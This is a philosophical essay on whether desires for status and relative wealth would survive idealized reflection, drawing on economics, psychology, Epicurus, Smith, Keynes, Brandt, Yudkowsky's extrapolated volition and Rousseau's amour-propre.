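# Desires for status and relative wealth under idealized reflection

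## What positional desires are and what it means to idealize them

Many people want more wealth or higher status than others, not just enough for themselves. Economists test for this by asking people which of two societies with the same prices they would rather live in. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while everyone else earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while everyone else earned $200,000. *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) made choices of this form familiar. The second income would buy twice as much, so anyone who valued money only for what it buys should choose the second society, yet many people choose the first. They have a positional desire, which is a desire whose satisfaction depends on how one stands relative to others. Hunger is not positional, because a meal satisfies it regardless of what other people eat.

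Positional desires have a poor reputation. Whether they deserve it depends partly on what would happen to them if the people who have them knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. The answer may well differ among these desires, so the first step is to distinguish the different kinds.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never quite defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Unlike shoes, Old Masters and coastline can't be produced in larger quantities each year. In other cases the limit is social. A status symbol no longer marks anyone out once everybody owns it, and a holiday spot stops being undiscovered as visitors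 arrive. Hirsch worried that once economic growth has fed and clothed a population, it leads people to want positional goods, which it cannot supply.

Something has to determine who gets positional goods. Sometimes too many people crowd in and spoil the good, and sometimes the richest bidders win it in what is in effect an auction. Hirsch described competition for leadership jobs as a lengthening obstacle course, in which more applicants spend more years in education to reach posts that once required less of it. In both the auction and the obstacle course, a person's access to the good depends on her rank in something else, usually income or qualifications.

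It follows that someone who doesn't care about rank for its own sake may still have reason to want it. Suppose ten houses overlook a bay. A buyer who loves the sea would want the view just as much if she were the last person alive, but to get it she must be among the ten highest bidders. Tyssedal emphasizes that wasteful competition can therefore arise among people who have no interest in status. This also makes the choice between the two societies harder to interpret. An economist can stipulate that prices are the same in both, but a respondent may still suspect that in the second one they would be outbid for a house on the bay.

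Later writers changed the definition. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others in its category. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its worth to the person who has it depends on that person's place in the distribution of the good. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's notion explains more, and that may be right for studying markets. Brighouse and Swift's notion is more useful for studying desires, because it concerns what a good is worth to the person who has it rather than how many units exist.

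Even so, it covers two different kinds of good, which Cass (2023) distinguishes in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*. A university degree is a *position-sensitive* good. It helps its holder get a job only if rival applicants have less education, but that depends on how employers hire, which could change. Brighouse and Swift mention allocating jobs by lottery, which would end this dependence on rivals' education, though hardly anyone wants it. First place in a race is a *position-defined* good. It consists in finishing ahead of everyone else, so no reform, such as giving every runner a gold medal, could separate its value from the position.

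Wealth is position-sensitive insofar as people want it for the sake of respect. Cass points to Maoist China, where by common standards great wealth brought stigma and poverty counted as evidence of commitment to the cause. A reflective person who wants to be richer than her neighbours so that they will respect her can therefore find out whether respect has to depend on wealth where she lives, while a runner who wants to win has nothing comparable to find out.

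### Wanting to be above and wanting not to be below

Another distinction affects more directly whether people's desires can be satisfied together. A *superiority desire* is a desire to stand above others, while a *parity desire* is a desire not to stand below them. The two are easy to confuse because anyone who is ahead of everybody has satisfied both.

Suppose Vera, Tom and Idris each want to earn more than the other two. Vera can't earn more than Tom while he earns more than her, and the same is true of any other pair, so at most one of the three can get what they want. If the top two tie, nobody does. Weaker versions of the desire can be satisfied for at most two of them. If each wants to earn more than the average of the three, they can't all succeed, because three numbers can't all exceed their own average. If each wants only to earn more than at least one of the others, whoever earns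 least will still fail.

Now suppose that each wants only not to be poorer than either of the others. Vera's desire requires *v* ≥ *t* and *v* ≥ *i*, and the others' desires have the same form. All three desires are satisfied if and only if *v* = *t* = *i*, and it doesn't matter whether each person has $20,000 or $100,000. Parity desires can therefore be satisfied together, unlike superiority desires within a single ranking. But if Idris instead has a superiority desire and it is satisfied, Vera and Tom will be poorer than he is, so their parity desires will not be satisfied.

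Cass argues that a rank everyone shares can still be a rank. The example is the standing of citizens in two societies where everyone has the same liberties, schooling and income. In the first, it is common knowledge that people have the same things, and that they have them because they are one another's equals. In the second, nobody knows what anybody else has. Only people in the first society enjoy the status of equals. That status is position-defined because it consists in having no one above or below. People who share it can still receive quite unequal esteem, for example as actors, athletes or owners of rare paintings. Cass also quotes Adam Smith's remark that a respectable day-labourer of Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, which shows a humbler desire for parity, since the labourer does not want to outdress anyone.

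The choice between the two societies cannot show whether someone has a parity desire or a superiority desire, because earning $50,000 among people on $25,000 satisfies both and earning $100,000 among people on $200,000 frustrates both. A third society in which everyone earns $50,000 would distinguish them, since a person with only a parity desire should be content there, unlike someone with a superiority desire.

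Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, ran a similar test using respect instead of income. They put 226 students into groups of five and had them rate one another based on invented personality scores. They then falsely told each student that the others had rated her 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale, and that the rest of the group had averaged 4 or 6. Students with a 6 reported higher well-being when the others had a 4 than when the others also had a 6, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = .051). Well-being did not detectably differ between students told that everyone had a 6 and those told that everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that people want more respect than others get, and that being highly respected along with everyone else does not improve their well-being.

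Students' mood shortly after they received fictitious scores is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The experimenters had also told the students that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise, so a student alone at the top could expect to become leader, while one who tied with four others could not. Some of the extra well-being may have come from the prospect of leading. In a second study, a survey of 715 people with no leadership post at stake, most preferred to have higher status than others even if that meant lower status for everybody in absolute terms. Superiority desires do seem to be common, but it is harder to say how much of any given person's concern for rank is a desire for superiority and how much is a desire for parity.

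### Status, and how it differs from wealth

Status is harder to measure than money because it is standing in the eyes of others. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways people gain it. They can use dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, or earn prestige, which is deference that others give freely.

Their explanation of prestige starts from the human habit of learning by imitation. Learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them did better than those who copied at random. Copying well requires being near the model, often for a long time, so learners came to ingratiate themselves with the people they wanted to learn from, in effect offering deference in exchange for access. Once many learners did this, newcomers could save effort by starting with the people who already received deference.

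Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, review studies from North America and from small-scale societies elsewhere, and conclude that dominance and prestige are distinct and that both are effective ways to gain rank. Patrick Durkee, Aaron Lukaszewski and David Buss, however, have questioned whether dominance is needed to explain human rank. Someone who wants prestige wants other people to think well of her, which they generally will only if she seems able and willing to be useful to them, whereas someone who wants dominance wants them to fear her. This distinction matters here even if dominance is the rarer route to rank, because an argument that shamed someone out of wanting dominance might not change her desire for prestige.

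Relative wealth and status often go together, but not always. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, cite a university research group in which status depended on technical skill and was unrelated to income. They add that money gives a person status only among people who have less money.

People who want to be richer than others may want the wealth itself or want to be seen as richer. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these desires by giving 4,934 Americans hypothetical choices that varied a person's own income, the average income, and what others believed that person's income to be. It estimates that being richer than others matters at most 19.3 percent as much as having others think so. However, to discourage respondents from flattering themselves, the researchers paid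 them for guessing what most other respondents would choose, so the figure measures people's own desires only to the extent that they projected those desires onto everyone else. Still, it suggests that a large part of what looks like a desire for relative wealth is a desire for status.

### How a means becomes an end

People want something instrumentally when they want it as a means to something else, and terminally when they want it for its own sake. The house-buyer's desire for a high income is instrumental, because she would stop caring how her income compared with other people's if there were ten thousand houses instead of ten. But plenty of people still want to be ahead when it gets them nothing further, which needs some explanation.

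The usual explanation for why people desire status is evolutionary. On this account, our high-ranking ancestors got more food, safety, allies and mates, all of which help in raising children. People who cared more about rank tended to attain more of it and so left more descendants, who inherited the desire. The desire didn't depend on knowing why rank was useful, and it doesn't automatically go away when rank stops bringing those benefits.

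Learning within a single life can similarly make people want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means. John Stuart Mill observed that money is desirable only for what it buys, yet many people come to want it for itself through long association with those things. He thought the same of power and fame. A child who finds that coming top of the class brings praise and treats may, thirty years later, want to come top in other things without thinking of either.

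Evidence for the evolutionary half comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. It measured status by physical strength and size, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. The overall correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19. The correlation was 0.18 among both foragers and farmers, which counts against the idea that status began to improve reproductive success only when agriculture brought large differences in property. High-status men's advantage came more from mating and fertility than from their children's survival. According to the paper, the best hunters among foragers attract more partners to share with, more allies and more fertile wives.

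A correlation of 0.19 is modest. It corresponds to less than four percent of the variation in reproduction among men, and the comparable correlation between rank and mating among other male primates is 0.80. But selection works over many generations, so it does not need a large advantage. A more serious problem is that the figures link reproduction to *having* status, or to traits that confer it, while the claim is about *wanting* status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi plausibly treat the desire for status as one of the traits that help people acquire rank, but none of their 288 results measures that desire directly. Their data also cover only men.

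High rank also did not always bring everything on the list. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, men of high rank by either route had more support from allies, more deference from rivals, more children within marriage and more affairs, but did not receive more food from others than their peers did, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. Competition for status among Tsimane women was less overt but equally important.

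Anderson and colleagues reviewed a wide range of psychological studies to see whether the desire for status is fundamental. By this they mean roughly that it is universal, that it drives behaviour across many settings, that people fare badly when it goes unmet, and that it does not derive from another motive such as the need to belong. They conclude that it is fundamental, because people's self-esteem and their mental and physical health appear to depend on how much others respect them, and because people closely monitor their standing, across cultures, ages and both sexes. Other psychologists disagree, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Sceptics can also point to findings that wealth and power do little for happiness. Anderson and colleagues answer that wealth and power are not status, which they define as respect and voluntary deference. This is a fair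 answer, but it means their conclusion applies only to prestige, not dominance.

They also offer a second reason, unrelated to evolution, to expect people everywhere to want status. Every human group seems to have differences of status, and those at the top get attention, influence and first access to scarce things. Anyone growing up in such a group would have reason to learn to want status, so the desire could be universal without being innate. Calling the motive "fundamental" in the psychologists' sense also doesn't mean that it is worth keeping, and a person who has it may still wish to be rid of it.

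### Idealized reflection

Philosophers have long suspected that what is good for a person is not simply whatever she wants, since she may want things out of ignorance. A common remedy is to ask what she would want after *idealized reflection*, an imagined process in which she learns the facts, weighs the arguments and comes to know herself. Versions of this process differ in ways that matter for desires about rank.

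In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for bringing all the relevant information to mind, vividly and repeatedly, until one's desires settle. The test can rule out terminal desires as well as instrumental ones. No fact about means can refute a wish to be first for its own sake, but dwelling on the facts might make the wish fade. Brandt expected desires exaggerated by early deprivation, among others, to fail the test. An example might be the desire for wealth in a person who grew up poor and cannot stop accumulating it. However, a desire can pass the test simply because it is hard to change. If natural selection produced the desire for rank, that desire may resist any amount of vivid information, and its survival would be better evidence of its origin than of its merit.

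In Peter Railton's version, the fully informed self is an adviser. The test is what this self would want the actual self to want, in the actual self's situation, rather than what it would want for itself. "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. This distinction matters for positional desires because an informed self who had lost all taste for rank might still advise her actual self to pursue it, if good jobs where she lives go to those with the highest standing, or if she could not help being miserable at the bottom.

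Both of these are *full-information accounts*. John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), puts less weight on new facts and more on consistency. A person starts with her firmest judgements about particular cases and the general principles that seem to explain them. Where they clash, she revises one or the other until they fit. Rawls devised the method for judgements about justice, but it extends naturally to a person's view of her own ambitions. Someone may enjoy looking down on her colleagues and also believe that nobody should have to put up with being looked down on. To keep both, she must find a principle that exempts her, and she may not find one she can accept.

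Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names Rawls and Railton among the antecedents of an account by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky extends a person's present way of deciding by adding knowledge, arguments, and self-knowledge. A friend who asked for orange juice would want lemonade if they knew there was no juice in the refrigerator. A man bent on revenge might give it up after hearing arguments about what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. The example for self-knowledge comes closest to positional desires. A woman believes that she wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness, but she would change her mind if a printout of her emotions showed her how much of that desire was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

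A desire to outrank a colleague might disappear, as in the green shoes example. It might also survive the printout, if the person looked at her own competitiveness and liked it. Arbital adds that self-knowledge should bring some increase in self-control, but concedes that this raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which. For an ambitious person, the outcome depends mostly on the answer, because if her ambition guides her reflection, she will probably approve of it.

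Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), a proposal for what a very capable AI should be asked to do, applies this kind of idealization to everyone. The AI would act on the wishes that people would share after idealization.

The desire for rank raises two questions. The first is whether a person who knew the facts, had heard the arguments and understood her own motives would still want to stand above others, would want only not to stand below them, or would want neither. The second arises if many people would still want to stand above others. They cannot all do so in the same ranking, however well informed they are, so anyone who hopes to give people what they would want on reflection has to decide how to handle the conflict.

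## The view that reflection would dissolve the desire for rank

According to a very old view, a person who saw her situation clearly would stop caring whether she ranked above anyone else. People have given four arguments for this view: the desire for rank rests on false beliefs, it is a means we no longer need, it would fade if we kept the facts vividly in mind, and its evolutionary origin discredits it. A desire could survive some of these arguments but not others.

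### False beliefs about what rank brings

Epicurus, who taught in Athens until his death in 270 BC, thought that happiness consists in freedom from bodily pain and mental distress, and that philosophy should cure people of desires that interfere with it. In *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of short sayings, he sorted desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither and come only from groundless opinion. An ancient note on the passage gives the desires for crowns and for public statues of oneself as examples of the last kind. Epicurus argued against pursuing riches and fame roughly as follows.

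1. People want wealth and fame without limit because they believe that these will make them safe and content.
2. The belief is false. The wealth a person needs is limited and easy to get, and a quiet life away from the crowd is safer than an eminent one.
3. When a desire rests on a belief, it goes when the belief goes.
4. So a person who knew the truth would not want wealth or fame without limit.

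According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), Epicurus thought that most people have an unacknowledged fear of death and of punishment after it. The fear makes them anxious, so they seek wealth and power for protection, which exposes them to the dangers they hope to avoid. This would explain why they never have enough, since no amount of money protects anyone from dying.

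The second premise is true of some people and not others, as Epicurus recognized. He allowed that if famous people live securely, they have got what they naturally sought. The classicist A. A. Long points out that Epicurean contentment also depends on surroundings that supply the basic goods and are largely free from serious harm. The argument therefore applies best to people who are already safe and fed.

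A further difficulty comes from Epicurus's own test, which counts a desire as unnecessary if leaving it unfulfilled causes no pain. If Anderson and colleagues are right that people's self-esteem and health depend on how much others respect them, the desire for respect looks necessary. Epicurus could reply that being overlooked hurts only people who think it matters, so the pain comes from groundless opinion. But according to an ancient summary of his school's teaching, the wise man will care about his reputation just enough to avoid contempt. That is close to a parity desire, so even the Epicurean cure seems to remove the wish to stand above others but leave the wish not to stand below them.

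Adam Smith told the best-known story of someone who learns too late that greatness was not worth pursuing. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a poor man's son, "whom Heaven in its anger has visited with ambition", admires the rich and thinks he would be content if he had their palaces, carriages and servants. He works without rest to get them, and flatters people he despises. In the first month he puts up with more discomfort than he would have suffered in a lifetime from lacking these luxuries. Old and ill, he sees that wealth and greatness are trinkets, no better at giving ease than the gadgets some people like to carry in their pockets. He wanted greatness for the sake of ease, and would not have wanted it had he known that pursuing it would take away more ease than having it would give.

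AdamSmithWorks, in *The Poor Man's Son According to Adam Smith and Hilary Mantel*, notes that the story comes just after Smith discusses people who ruin themselves buying trinkets and just before he explains why the pursuit of wealth is nevertheless good for society. Pearsall, in *Adam Smith's Circle of Ambition*, finds the same ambivalence throughout Smith's treatment of ambition, which keeps commerce moving but makes ambitious people less happy.

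The old man may not be a good judge. Smith remarked that this gloomy philosophy comes to everyone in sickness or low spirits, and that in better health we see palaces in a more agreeable light. He did think the gloomy view was accurate about how little satisfaction such things give. But the old man is complaining partly about his toil, which someone who inherited the palace would not have to regret. The palace could still have some value even if it wasn't worth that much work.

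The larger problem is that people want more from wealth than ease. Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* explains that Smith thought people seek riches largely because others look favourably on the rich. He wrote that a palace might be no more use than a case of pocket tools to a man alone on a desert island, but that in society the palace is clearly worth more to him because other people see it. The poor man's son was wrong about the comfort wealth would bring, but a man who wanted to be looked at, and was, did not make that kind of mistake. He may still have been wrong to think that admiration would make him happy, but some people want admiration whether or not it does. And a person who wants to come first for its own sake has no belief about its benefits that the facts could correct.

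### A means that outlived its purpose

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the love of money would lose its respectability once people had enough. He expected that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. Until then, society had reason to honour avarice because it built up capital. Afterwards, people would still value money as a means to enjoyment, but they would admit that loving it as a possession was "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

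As an argument about reflection, this has two premises. The first is that people came to prize accumulation because it relieved scarcity, which it no longer does in a world of plenty. The second is that anyone who sees that a habit no longer serves its purpose will drop it, or will think of it as an illness if she can't. It follows that a clear-sighted person in a rich society would not want to pile up money for its own sake.

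Keynes did not extend this to rank. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above others. Growth can satisfy the absolute needs, but he thought the relative ones might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. He also expected many people to go on blindly pursuing wealth unless they found some substitute, though the rest would no longer have to applaud them. In the society he hoped for, people would honour those who know how to enjoy the day. But honouring people gives them prestige, and presumably some people would want more of it than their neighbours have. Keynes was describing a change in what earns respect, like the one that made wealth shameful in Maoist China, rather than an end to the desire for respect.

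Keynes's hundred years are nearly over. Roberts, in *Imagine There's No Scarcity* (2025), puts real output per person in the United States at about $9,000 in 1930 and about $70,000 now, an increase near the top of Keynes's range. Roberts is himself wealthy, feels no scarcity and no longer makes getting richer a priority. Yet he often dreams that he is back at the office in humiliating situations, and he thinks that if he still worked among his peers, worry about status would plague him when awake too. One man's account of himself is weak evidence, but it fits Keynes's distinction, since wealth met his needs without ending his concern for rank. A defender of Keynes could answer that the gains were shared very unequally, so the general plenty he had in mind has not arrived, and that customs formed over thousands of years of scarcity may take more than a century to change.

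The premise that people should drop a desire once its original purpose has gone is also flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Epicurus as saying that friendship began in usefulness but that we should choose it for its own sake. Someone who takes up walking on a doctor's orders may come to love it and keep it up after she recovers, and nobody would call that a disorder. The argument works only if the desired thing has nothing else to offer.

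Keynes did supply such a claim about money. Money is for spending, so someone who always saves it misses its point and never gets to enjoy anything. In Keynes's image, he doesn't love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. This criticism applies to hoarding but on the whole not to rank, because someone who comes first can enjoy it the same day.

### Running Brandt's test

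Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy can apply even to desires that rest on no belief, because it depends on how exposure to the facts would affect a desire, not on whether the facts contradict a belief. The argument is that a desire is irrational if it would not survive this therapy, and that the desire for rank is irrational because it would not survive.

Brandt took the mechanism from the psychology of conditioning. Suppose people want something because they associate it with something pleasant, as Mill thought they come to want money. If they repeatedly encounter it without the pleasant thing, the desire weakens. Psychologists call this extinction. Brandt thought vivid thoughts could have the same effect as events. The person has to call the facts to mind while the desire is active. Nobody may add praise, blame or appeals to authority, because then pressure rather than the facts might cause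 the change.

Suppose Nadia, an architect with plenty of money, wants to earn more than any other partner in her firm. She should first find out whether she wants this as a means to something else. If she would stop caring once she learned that pay has no influence on who gets the best commissions, that information is enough and she doesn't need therapy. If she would still care, she then collects the relevant facts. Her pleasure at the last pay rise lasted about a week. As soon as she overtook two of the partners, she began comparing herself with the head of a bigger firm. Her colleagues hardly ever think about her salary. The extra work takes up most of her weekends. She remembers her father reading out her class ranking at dinner, with great warmth when she had come top. For several months she goes over these facts whenever she feels the desire, especially before the annual pay talks.

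If Nadia's wish to come top came from her father's approval, it might well fade as she repeatedly pictures coming top without any approval following. But at work, coming top still brings congratulations, and these rebuild the association that her evening exercises weaken. She also has to picture *all* the relevant facts, including what it feels like to win. If being ahead is pleasant in itself, and not only because of the approval that once came with it, picturing it vividly will give her that pleasure and may strengthen the wish.

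The test's result therefore depends on where a desire came from, and often the test would weaken a desire without eliminating it. Nadia's wish to overtake more people seems likely to fade, because she has seen that after each success she just compares herself with people further ahead. A wish not to be the worst-paid partner seems more likely to survive, because being at the bottom may seem just as unpleasant the hundredth time she pictures it. Experiments would have to establish how many people would respond like Nadia.

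Brandt's definition also has a problem, because dwelling on a true fact can put a person off something without giving her any reason against it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a man who vividly pictured what goes on in people's insides might lose all desire to eat in company, which would hardly show that wanting to have dinner with friends was irrational. Weekends lost to work do seem to be a reason for Nadia to care less about her pay, but Brandt's test measures only how thinking about them affects her desire. Brandt could accept this, since he offered his definition as a replacement for the ordinary idea of a rational desire, not as an account of it. But then Nadia may fairly ask why she should mind having a desire that is irrational in his sense.

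### Learning where the desire came from

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origin of a value, such as the desire for rank, as a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, and it is in fact true of one species. But you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

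1. Natural selection gave people the sense that high rank is worth having.
2. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, whether or not it was worth having.
3. Someone who learns that a process of this kind produced her judgement can no longer rely on that judgement.
4. So once a person learns why high rank seems worth having, its seeming so gives her no reason to think that it is.

The argument from natural selection works equally well against nearly everything people care about, including love and knowledge. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, and curious people presumably did too. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments for this reason, and they themselves consider arguments against all our values at once the least plausible kind. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a more selective version, arguing that evolution undermines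 egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. The desire to outrank others might seem egoistic, but anyone who singles it out has to explain how it differs from love and curiosity.

The desire for rank may differ from other evolved desires in what people can say in its favour once they know its origin. A mother who learns why selection favoured parental love can still find in her child everything she loved. A person who wants to stand above others will often say that she wants to be good at her work, respected or safe, but she could have all of these without anybody standing below her. If she finds nothing else good about rank, the evolutionary story explains why it seemed to matter anyway. But someone else may say that winning is good in itself, and it is hard to see why this is a worse final answer than a curious person's answer that it is good to know things.

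A second difference is that rank usually comes at someone else's expense. This is a serious objection to wanting rank, but it is a moral one that would be just as strong whether the desire came from schooling or evolution.

The evolutionary story is more useful for predicting particular mistakes. Someone who felt fully content after one success would stop competing and others would overtake her, so we should expect selection to have made people overestimate how satisfied the next step up will leave them. Nadia can check this against her own pay rises. But then her mistaken beliefs about satisfaction discredit her desire, and evolution only explains why she keeps making the same mistake. This is the argument Epicurus and Smith made, with a better account of why the error is so common.

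A deeper difficulty is that a desire, unlike the belief the pill produced, can't be true or false. Dale and Saad observe that nobody could debunk the rules of etiquette by showing where our attitudes came from, because our attitudes determine those rules. If what is good for a person is whatever she would want after reflection, as full-information accounts imply, then her good can't be debunked this way either, since selection didn't have to track any independent fact to get it right. The debunking argument therefore works against someone who thinks high rank is worth having whether or not anyone wants it, but not against someone who says only that she wants it. Learning the origin of the desire may still put her off it, though whether people do disown such motives when they recognize them is a question for psychology.

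### A dictator with nothing left to fear

In April 2026, several of these arguments came up in a dispute about what a dictator would want after reflection. In the forum essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) imagined Putin with everything he wanted, no need to hold on to power, and the ability to learn any fact and make himself wiser. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition". A commenter pointed out that the correct term for one person is "extrapolated volition", since "coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's wishes.) Habryka thought Putin would probably create a good world, although many people assume he would still do terrible things.

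The main reason resembles Keynes's argument about avarice. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever his own tastes are, so much of his cruelty is a means of staying in power. A completely secure ruler would have no use for it. But Habryka doesn't expect such a ruler to lose interest in status. Habryka grants that Putin probably loves being adored and respected, but adds that his admirers don't have to suffer for it. So even the optimistic side of this dispute expects the desire for prestige to survive, though Habryka expects the pursuit of dominance to disappear.

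Thane Ruthenis, replying to the essay, doubted even that, because plenty of people seem to enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and terrorizing someone may give a pleasure that admiration can't replace. Another commenter worried that means "leak" into ends, so that a man who has been ruthless all his life might defend his ruthlessness long after he needed it. Habryka answered that ordinary moral reflection works against this, because people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone differently and try not to be ruled by accidents of their past. Ruthenis conceded that someone who became wise enough might lose the taste for tyranny, but was unwilling to bet the future on it.

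Neither side had much evidence. One commenter observed that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. This is evidence against Habryka's view, though a ruler whom nobody can restrain may still be afraid. Another commenter had looked at hereditary rulers under little pressure and judged that about half ruled fairly well. None of these rulers went through anything like idealized reflection, so their conduct shows at most how security affects people who haven't reflected in that way.

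*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply posted in May, argued that the result depends on the order in which a person gains knowledge and abilities. If Hitler, for example, first learned all about economics, sociology and psychology, he might see that the Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and give up his hatred. If he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might use it to prevent anything he learned later from changing his values. An ambitious person could protect her ambition in the same way. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to consider every possible order and to act only where the results agree. This keeps the AI from acting on a result that depends on the order, but it does not settle which result reflects what the person really wants.

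The reply also suggested that an all-knowing Hitler might keep his hatred because it is enjoyable to feel superior to someone. A commenter answered that whether he is superior is a question of fact, and that his enjoyment would change if he faced the answer. That seems right for anyone who thinks he is a better kind of human being than other people, since he may look for the fact that makes him better and not find it. But a man who enjoys being the richest person in his country may check the figures and find that he is right.

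## Rousseau's view that the need for esteem can be reformed but not removed

Epicurus thought people could give up the wish for eminence without losing anything they needed. Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778), a philosopher from Geneva, described the damage this wish does at much greater length. For a long time most readers thought he condemned it outright, but many scholars now interpret him as saying that anyone who lives among other people needs them to recognize her worth, and that this need turns into a wish to stand above everyone else only under bad conditions. On this view, the need for recognition might survive reflection even if the wish for superiority did not.

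### Two kinds of self-love

In a note to his *Discourse on the Origin and Foundations of Inequality among Men* (1755, known as the Second Discourse), Rousseau distinguished two feelings that could both be called self-love. *Amour de soi* is care for one's own preservation and comfort, and every animal has it. *Amour-propre* is concern with one's standing relative to others and in their eyes. A woman who mends her roof to keep the rain out acts from amour de soi. If she also wants her roof to be better than her neighbour's, and wants him to notice, she acts from amour-propre too.

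The philosopher Frederick Neuhouser, whose 2008 book *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that amour-propre is relative in two ways. It seeks a standing compared with other people, and that standing consists in their opinions. A miser who secretly checks that he is richer than everyone on his street has a positional desire, but if he doesn't care whether they know, he lacks the second feature of amour-propre. Amour-propre could in principle be a desire for superiority or for parity, and much of the dispute about Rousseau is over whether it has to be for superiority.

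People without amour-propre could hurt but not insult one another. Rousseau imagined that when the earliest humans lost food to someone stronger, they felt the loss but did not resent it, as if it were a natural event. To take offence, they would have needed to care what the thief thought of them.

### How comparison became harmful

Rousseau explained amour-propre with a story about how it could have developed. In the beginning people wander alone in the forests and have no lasting ties, so nobody has a reputation. They first feel pride when they learn to trap other animals and notice that their own species is superior. Rousseau thought this prepared them to claim, much later, that they were superior as individuals.

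Later they build huts and settle as families near other families. Young people from neighbouring huts see one another every day, start comparing one another, and form ideas of merit and beauty that lead them to prefer some people to others. They fall in love and become jealous. Neighbours gather in front of the huts or around a large tree to sing and dance, and each person looks at the others and wants them to look back. The best singers and dancers and the strongest and best-looking people win the most esteem. Rousseau called this the first step towards inequality and vice, because it made some people vain and scornful and others ashamed and envious.

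Once people have the idea of respect, everyone claims a right to it. Someone who is injured also sees contempt in the injury, and often minds the contempt more, so revenge becomes bloody. Yet Rousseau thought this period was the happiest and most stable humanity has known. People already had amour-propre, but each could make his own clothes, bow and canoe, so nobody had to please anyone else to live.

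Farming and metalworking ended that independence. Farmers and smiths came to need each other's grain and iron, and people divided the land into private property. Differences in strength and skill, which had mattered little before, now made one man rich while another who worked just as hard had barely enough to eat. People needed one another's help and gave it more readily to those they thought well of, so anyone who lacked talent or merit had a reason to fake it. In Rousseau's words, "Being and appearing became two entirely different things". People then tried to raise their fortunes relative to others', mostly to stand above them rather than because they needed the money.

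He also explained why this competition ends up being about money. People rank one another by wealth, by nobility or office, by power and by personal merit. The other distinctions all grew out of personal merit, but wealth can buy the rest. Rousseau claimed that the rich enjoy what they have only because others lack it, and that they would stop being happy if the poor stopped being miserable.

Rousseau argues that even people who succeed in making others depend on them do not get the real esteem they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* explains that people who depend on a superior have an incentive to misrepresent what they think, so their admiration cannot satisfy him. Epicurus and Smith made a different objection, that eminence fails to bring safety or ease. Rousseau's is a good objection to dominance and bought deference, but it does not apply to the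 best dancer under the tree, whose neighbours had nothing to gain by pretending to admire her.

Rousseau denied that his story was actual history, and Neuhouser reads it as a device for separating what is natural in human psychology from what society adds. It would fail as history at the first step, because humans have always lived in groups. The later steps are more plausible. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's results for foragers fit Rousseau's view that people competed for esteem before agriculture. But they can't show whether farming and property made this competition more harmful, and his remedies depend on that claim.

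### An education and a constitution

Rousseau published two books in 1762 that offer remedies. *Emile* describes how a tutor might bring up an imaginary boy so that amour-propre does him and others little harm.

The tutor begins by delaying Emile's comparison of himself with others. During childhood Emile learns to deal with things rather than with people's opinions, and he has no classmates to compete with. When he makes something well, the tutor praises the work without asking whose it is, and if Emile proudly says he made it, the tutor answers that it doesn't matter who did.

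As Emile becomes interested in other people, the tutor keeps him away from courts and grand parties and shows him suffering instead. Rousseau thought that when we see a happy man we resent not being in his place, but when we see a man in pain we imagine feeling what he feels and are glad that we don't. A boy who first gets to know other people through their misfortunes should therefore feel sympathy before he has had much chance to envy anyone. To keep him from looking down on those who suffer, the tutor makes him see that he could suffer the same things.

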